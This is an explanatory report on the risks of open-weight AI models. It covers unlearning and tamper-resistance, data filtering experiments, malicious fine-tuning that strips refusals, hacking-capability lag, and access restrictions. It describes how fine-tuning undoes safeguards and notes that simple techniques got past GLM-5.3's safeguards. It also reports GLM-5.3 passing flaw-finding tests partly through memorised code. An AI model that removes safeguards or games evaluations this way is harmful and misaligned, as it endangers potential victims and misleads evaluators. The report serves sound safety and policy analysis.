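If refusals are weak because the model still has the underlying knowledge, a developer can try to remove that knowledge after the main training with unlearning methods. One of the best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on a forbidden subject produces roughly random internal activations, while activations on other subjects change little. Another, circuit breaking, redirects the internal activations that harmful text triggers.

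Tamper-resistant training aims more broadly to make harmful changes to the weights as laborious as possible. In some versions, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until the attacks fail. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make an attack too laborious to be worthwhile.

So far, safety training is easy to remove once the weights are public. Researchers measure an attack in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once on a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can typically undo unlearning and safety training within dozens of steps, and even the best methods withstand only several hundred when someone other than their inventors runs the attack. The inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Some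 of this gap comes from the different units, because 300 steps with 16 examples each use 4,800 examples. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking can fail even without an attack. It initially suppressed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. But the protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The model must have retained the knowledge, since that text couldn't have taught it.

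Larger models may make the problem worse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared RMU with filtering the training data at several model sizes. RMU became less robust relative to filtering as the models grew, and at the largest size an attacker needed one-thirteenth as much text to reverse RMU as to undo their best filter.

Defences are hard to rank because each research group chooses its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, and offers a common test covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. A defence that stops one kind may do nothing against another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make.

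### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by filtering its pretraining data, the text it learns from before any post-training.

The researchers began with a list of terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent passed and went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a small classifier, which kept harmless documents, such as ordinary biology texts, and rejected the others. In the final phase of training, the researchers discarded about 5 per cent of the documents when they used the classifier and 9 per cent when they used the list alone.

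The classifier needed 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, because it only had to read the documents that the list had caught.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used filtered data for some and unfiltered data for one. The models were otherwise alike, so any difference between them should come from the filter.

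To measure the difference, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The standard set of questions is a poor test, since someone who always picks the longest of four answers gets 46 per cent right. So they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

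The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. The Wikipedia text that had undone circuit breaking had no effect on them, because they had no hidden biology knowledge for it to restore.

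O'Brien and colleagues question whether 10,000 steps is enough and admit that it isn't much. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run many more, and the whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The developers of the harmless question set and its documents reported spending over $200,000 on them, and assembling dangerous material would take rarer expertise. That's plausible, but nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need. Its cost would be more likely to stop an amateur than a government laboratory.

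A filtered model can also use information that it never learned, and it answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. A model that can search the web could find passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. This may underrate the help, because experts search better than novices. Casper and colleagues suspect that the same holds for models, but they know of no test of this in large models.

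The researchers also trained the filtered models on false biology documents, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because exposure to the subject helped them guess.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

O'Brien and colleagues used a small model, with 6.9 billion weights, and did not train it to match the best models of that size. The 2026 experiments used even smaller models but compared different sizes, which gives some idea of what happens as models grow.

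Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, because a model can learn a surprising amount from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The factor of 7,000 measures how much the filter slows learning during the original training, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model can catch up far faster.

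Rathi and Radford also addressed a common worry about filtering, that a model has to understand a subject to know when to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained without the filtered words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't start refusing other questions. It only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. A model trained with whole documents filtered out did less well, and it also refused many harmless requests.

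Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained for one step in reverse on some of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker must train the model on before it matches an unfiltered one.

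| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | RMU after filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression lengthens the attack more in larger models, making it about 20 times as long at the largest size. But two million tokens is still only about 15 novels' worth of text, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data.

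Filtering alone failed after only 100,000 tokens here, whereas the models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 300 million. But the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the filtered model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one, which may require little more than learning the style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The subjects and model sizes also differed. So a claim that a safeguard survives a certain number of tokens means little without a description of the test, as *TamperBench* argues.

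The best evidence for a model closer to those people use comes from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After both models were trained the same way to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no substantial effect.

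This is discouraging, but it's a weak test of filtering. Halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. Filtering could still get harder as models grow, because a larger model may learn more from the few documents the filter misses. Casper and colleagues regard this as an open question, and the trends in the small models aren't enough to answer it for models a thousand times larger.

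Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (including humans, other animals and plants), and ESM3-open, whose training data exclude many viral proteins. When the study began, nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models.

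### Why filtering suits some harms and not others

Filtering training data works best on precise facts that occur in relatively few documents. For example, a model can't infer from unrelated text which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air. If the virology papers are filtered out, an attacker has to supply those facts.

Filtering training data can't replace refusal training, because willingness to help with a crime is more an attitude than a body of facts, and an attitude doesn't depend on particular documents. Abuse, for example, takes only ordinary words and some idea of how people quarrel, and a model can get both from novels. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to explain why other groups had little success when they filtered out toxic text. Some of those filtered models were easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. Rathi and Radford suggest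 a reason. A model trained without medical text can easily recognise a medical question as unfamiliar, but one trained without toxic text has still seen the words that make up an insult, so it has more trouble recognising insults.

Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for niche topics. A model that has learned most of virology can probably fill a narrow gap from what it knows about neighbouring topics. If the developer widens the filter to prevent this, the model becomes less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

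In computer security, attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. To repair a flaw, someone first has to find it and understand how an attacker could use it, and both attack and defense depend on general programming skill. A developer could leave texts about hacking out of the training data, but a model that programs well could rediscover much of what they contain, and a model that couldn't would be a poor programmer. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The gap is unfortunate because most of the serious misuse that Anthropic and Google have disclosed is hacking, while filtering has been most successful against biological weapons, for which there are far fewer known cases.

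### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can ask how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, to find the most an attacker might get from it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

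They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its threshold for serious danger. In biology, a model is rated High if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat.

The malicious training raised gpt-oss's biology scores a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became better at biology. But the trained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

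On hacking tasks, the extra training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused them, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that even the maliciously trained model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to publish.

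The comparison with other open-weight models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the other models the same malicious training. The estimate of the upper limit is less certain. The researchers had fairly little specialist training data, used simple tools, and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a patient attacker might do better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. OpenAI was also judging a product that it wanted to release, although it published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the method.

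Even so, Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that such testing should be a necessary step.

OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss by arguing that the model was too weak to do serious harm even without its safeguards. That argument will stop holding as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, and wrote that developers would then need new methods to release them safely. Less than a year later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. CAISI did not test how much malicious training could further increase those abilities.

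## How much extra harm do open models make possible?

In August 2026 Z.ai showed how much a model like GLM-5.2 can gain from further training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, and Z.ai credits all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice tasks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the practice included looking for security flaws in controlled environments. When Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested both models at writing attack code, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Few attackers could have repeated this training, but they no longer need to because Z.ai has published GLM-5.3's weights.

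A more capable model doesn't automatically cause more harm, because attackers may already have other ways to do the same thing and their victims may have good defences. The debate about open release therefore centres on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, tools and information.

### Marginal risk, step by step

In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported what someone planning a pandemic could learn from an open-weight model, and concluded that the world had to avoid the spread of such weights. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the MIT researchers had not checked how much of this information was already on the internet. OpenAI and the research institute RAND later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people who had only the internet.

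Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out marginal risk. In a hypothetical example, a criminal gang wants to break into companies through software flaws that are fixed in updates the companies haven't installed.

The analysis first identifies the threat and who poses it. Zhang suggests describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This gang can run other people's software and has a few thousand dollars and a few weeks, but none of its members can write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

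The existing risk is what the gang could do without open models. It could buy an exploit or hire someone to write one. It could also use a closed model through a fake account or a stolen key and hope the host doesn't notice. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, without using the most advanced models, researchers can already find many of the bugs those models find, but a gang like this one doesn't employ such researchers.

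Existing defences limit the damage. A company that installs updates promptly is at little risk from this gang. Browsers also run web page code in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes over one component usually needs another flaw to get out.

The fourth step is to estimate the marginal risk by comparing the open model with older technology and with closed models. The Japanese institute used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model writes attack code, and a scoring tool runs the code to check what it achieves. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious stage, control over what the program does next, on eight of the 41 flaws, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached it on none, and Claude Opus 4.8,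 a closed model, on one. The test of GLM-5.3 cost about $680, or $17 per flaw, so a gang that could get no such exploit from GLM-5.2 could afford to try dozens of flaws with GLM-5.3.

Kapoor and colleagues then ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Companies can install updates faster, and software makers can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed American models had refused to help, Axios reports. But Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit, whereas defenders have to guard every way in and can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them freely on important systems.

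The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. The institute tested V8 on its own, so a successful attack would not necessarily have escaped Chrome's sandbox. The flaws were public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even finished exploits. The data would not cover a flaw that became public last week. The example also assumes that a lack of exploits holds the gang back. Saxe thinks that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but he expects privately run AI agents to help criminals with many tasks at once.

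In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models in automated vulnerability detection to be low, but warned that this could change as models improved. The risk from criminal gangs has probably risen since then, mainly for companies that are slow to update their software. A state hacking service with its own exploit writers gains less, though an open model still saves it time and leaves no record with a hosting company.

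### Can small steps add up to a large risk?

Estimates of extra harm depend heavily on what the open model is compared with. GLM-5.3 is much more capable than GLM-5.2, but it adds little ability beyond Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with restricted access. Compared with Mythos, it mostly adds the freedom to work unsupervised. Zhang recounts a warning from Bengio and colleagues that people need a shared baseline to compare results and that one is often hard to establish.

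A baseline that moves with every release can also hide a growing risk. Suppose ten developers publish a model one after another, and each release raises the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent over the level just before it. Every developer can honestly report a small marginal risk. Together they have raised the number of attacks by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63 per cent

If each developer points to the previous release as proof that a harmful ability is already available, no developer has to answer for the combined harm of all the releases. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss had this weakness because it rested partly on a comparison with other open-weight models whose developers had apparently reported no worst-case tests.

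The reply is that a developer decides only about its own model. If the tenth developer withholds its weights, the other nine models are still available, so it prevents only the last 5 per cent. This argument can defend one developer's release, provided that the release doesn't encourage others to publish too. It is weaker when applied to a government that can make rules for all ten. A government could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2025. It would also have to account for improvements in defences since then, which can reduce the total harm.

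### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It gives a rough idea of when attackers will be able to run, without supervision, a model as good at hacking as today's best.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models.

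AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a finished program does, and breaking encryption. Eighteen need only a general technical background, while eight normally take someone with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

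AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

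The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. For the price of one full-length run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

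The simulated network has no staff trying to stop the attack, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

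Such underestimates can be large. In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, worse than GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3 never submitted code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings, partly so that the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and its average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. A real attacker can take as long as necessary to find the right settings.

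Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a little in July. In the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. On ExploitBench it scored 32 per cent, compared with GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But it never made a target run code of its choosing, which the best closed models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

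GLM-5.3 came closer still. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. It produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic also found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but not past those of its own safeguarded models.

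GLM-5.3 had more trouble with long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents that required it to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test.

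Irregular also found a problem with tests in which a model looks for flaws that the testers have planted in open-source software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, explains that code memorised from training played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what the testers changed. This would not help it find a real flaw in the original, so such tests may overstate its skill.

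Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking differ. AsiaOne reports that CAISI puts it at around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several tests. For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

| Who measured | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
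| AISI | Leading models, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
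| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took roughly eight months to make that much progress. When closed models improve faster, the same lag can mean a larger difference in ability.

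Several of these testers have something to gain from the results. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments and customers distrust open weights, though it gains nothing from reporting that a rival's model nearly matches Mythos. Z.ai wants to impress customers, and Irregular works in AI security, where worry about AI attacks is good for business. CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival. On ExploitBench, at least, these interests made little difference to the scores. Z.ai reported about 8.70 points for GLM-5.3, close to the Japanese institute's 8.34, and CAISI got about 9.8 by counting the best of three attempts at each task.

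### What a few months are worth to defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted it to defensive work by selected partners, according to Chmura (2026) in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights after a two-week review. Anthropic's partners therefore had a little under five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues write that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

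After defenders find a flaw, the software maker has to write an update and users have to install it. Suppose the lag is 20 weeks, defenders find a flaw after eight, and the maker needs another eight to fix it. Users then have four weeks to install the update before attackers can download a model that could exploit the flaw. If the lag shrinks to 16 weeks, they have no time. The published update also helps attackers find the flaw. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after the Mythos announcement.

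Once an open-weight model is out, defenders can use it too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes two opposing views of who benefits more. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue has a point about defences that spread automatically, such as a browser update that reaches most users within days. But a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff may still be running last year's software, which would leave it as exposed to the ransomware gang as before.

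### Did the open models catch up by copying?

One possible reason for the short lag is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to make this quantity small:

−log( probability that its own model gives the stronger model's answer )

In the first step of InstructGPT's training, the model learned from demonstrations written by contractors. A stronger model can write the demonstrations instead, and it can also rank answers in place of the human raters. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not its weights. In 2023, researchers at Stanford turned Meta's smallest LLaMA model into an assistant with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600.

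People disagree about how much distillation explains. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in hindering its competitors, said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's improvement to reinforcement learning, which is plausible for hacking because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The model can try thousands of times and learn from its successes without seeing another model's answers. But it needs a few successes to learn from, and a stronger model's solutions could supply them. The two explanations could both be true, and a high test score alone doesn't show how a model gained its ability.

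Closed access can contain an ability for longer if open-weight developers depend on distillation, because a closed developer can then hold them back by limiting who may use its best model. If they mostly rely on their own training, restricting access will keep attackers from using the closed model but won't stop others from building an equivalent.

Z.ai presumably had no access to Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at building exploits within five months, no longer than the usual lag behind models that anyone can pay to use. This suggests that withholding Mythos did little to delay a rival. The evidence is imperfect because AISI saw a similar jump in GPT-5.5 in the same month as in Mythos, and Z.ai could have learned from that model or from later Claude models. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that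 governments should concentrate on tightening security. Even so, five months in which Anthropic's partners find thousands of flaws are useful, as long as software makers and users then fix them.

### Harm on record

The clearest recorded harm from open models comes from image generators rather than language models. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, counted 20,254 AI-generated images users posted to one dark-web forum within a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Offenders mainly used open image models, which they could run on their own computers and fine-tune on pictures of particular children.

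Open models clearly add marginal risk when they are used to make sexual images of people without their consent. Offenders could already edit photographs by hand, but only slowly, and a company that hosts an image generator can block such requests and report the user. The image itself is the harm, so victims cannot protect themselves with a software update. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models in this area and thought that plausible defences would be hard to build.

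The evidence for language models is thinner. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task over many steps. An open-source agent can also send its requests to a closed model, so the finding doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

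日本時事新聞 mentions a clearer case, in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud machines they had hijacked, but it doesn't name the model or the victims. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, many of the AI-made exploits and malware samples in real use are not very good. That assessment dates from June, before GLM-5.3.

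Closed models have a much longer record of misuse in hacking and fraud, partly because the companies that host them monitor how they are used. Investigators who examine a victim's machines can rarely tell which model wrote an exploit. They would probably notice a large rise in successful attacks, but would have trouble working out how much of it was due to open models.

GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits is well established, but how much damage people have done with it is largely unknown. Besides writing an exploit, an attacker has to find an unpatched target, get into its network, avoid detection and turn the break-in into money or secrets. Irregular's scenarios covered more of this work than ExploitBench did, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in far fewer of them than the best closed model did in its own test.

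### Biological weapons

Attacks with biological weapons are too rare for the historical record to show how much extra harm open models make possible. Suppose open models raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That would add 100 expected deaths a year, but most likely no such attack would happen for decades, and nobody could tell from the record that the risk had doubled, so researchers have to rely on experiments.

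The RAND and OpenAI studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. This comparison is the right one for marginal risk, but the models were those of 2023, and failing to find a significant difference isn't the same as finding none. Imagine a trial in which 10 per cent of the internet group and 20 per cent of the model group would succeed on average. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

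√( 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50 ) ≈ 0.07

The true difference of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so such a trial would miss a doubling of the success rate about 70 per cent of the time.

Later studies tested the models directly. In OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed OpenAI model on questions about practical lab knowledge and troubleshooting, according to Zhang. The best models on that test, including open-weight ones, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang reads the study as finding that the release could add new biological capabilities, though OpenAI judged the addition small enough to release the model.

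High scores on such questions don't show that a novice could make a pathogen. The novice would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Researchers can test hacking skills by running an exploit on a spare computer, but nobody can responsibly test a biological weapon that way. Researchers testing biological skills have to use harmless organisms or test individual laboratory steps, then guess how well the results apply to a real weapon.

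Developers have become less sure that they can rule out serious help from their strongest models. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still monitor that model and tighten its filters. If open-weight models lag by four to six months in general ability, they reached a similar overall level in the summer of 2026. They may know less biology, since developers can filter their training data, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. But a developer needs to settle whether a model could give serious help before publishing its weights, and David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is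 safe.

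## Who is left out when models are closed?

A developer that can't tell whether its model is safe to publish has good reason to keep the weights private. But some people then can't use the model at all, and others can't use it for what they need. They may live in a country the developer doesn't serve or work for an organization whose ownership rules it out. They may be unable to afford access, speak a language the model handles badly, or work under rules that stop them sending data to the host. Some want the model for a purpose the host prohibits, and some need to inspect or change the model itself, which they can't do through an app.

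### Countries and owners

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, which lists the places where people may use its API, had 188 entries in May 2026. It left out Hong Kong and eight members of the United Nations: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. About 1.7 billion people live in these places, a fifth of the world's population. The list for the app, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, has the same gaps. OpenAI's policy isn't the only obstacle, since the Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT and hardly any North Koreans can reach the open internet.

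People from unsupported countries can lose access even after they move abroad. According to *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI blocks users whose payment method comes from an unsupported country, so a Venezuelan in Madrid who pays with a card from home could lose access. Google also restricts its Gemini API to adults in certain regions.

Such rules are best at keeping out people who are willing to follow them. The Iranian officials and Russian propagandists whom Anthropic and OpenAI caught had used VPNs to get around them. A Cuban student could try the same, but would risk losing the account and everything in it.

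Anthropic also restricts access based on who owns a customer. Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this, and since September 2025 the company has refused any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. A games studio in Singapore that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese company therefore cannot use Claude, even if all its staff are Singaporean.

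Anthropic's main reason is that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries are. It also worries that these companies could distil its models and compete with American technology companies, including Anthropic. This second reason therefore serves Anthropic's business as well as national security.

### The June 2026 suspension

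On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

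| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A few partners |
| 12 June | The government issued its order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approved some users of Mythos 5 | No customers | A set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | No customers until the next day | The same US organisations |
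| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Users worldwide | The same, with talks about adding others |

Fortune (2026) reports that the approval of 26 June covered "certain trusted partners" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Four days later the government lifted the controls altogether, according to Anthropic and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial, perhaps because Mythos 5 was still going only to government-approved organisations.

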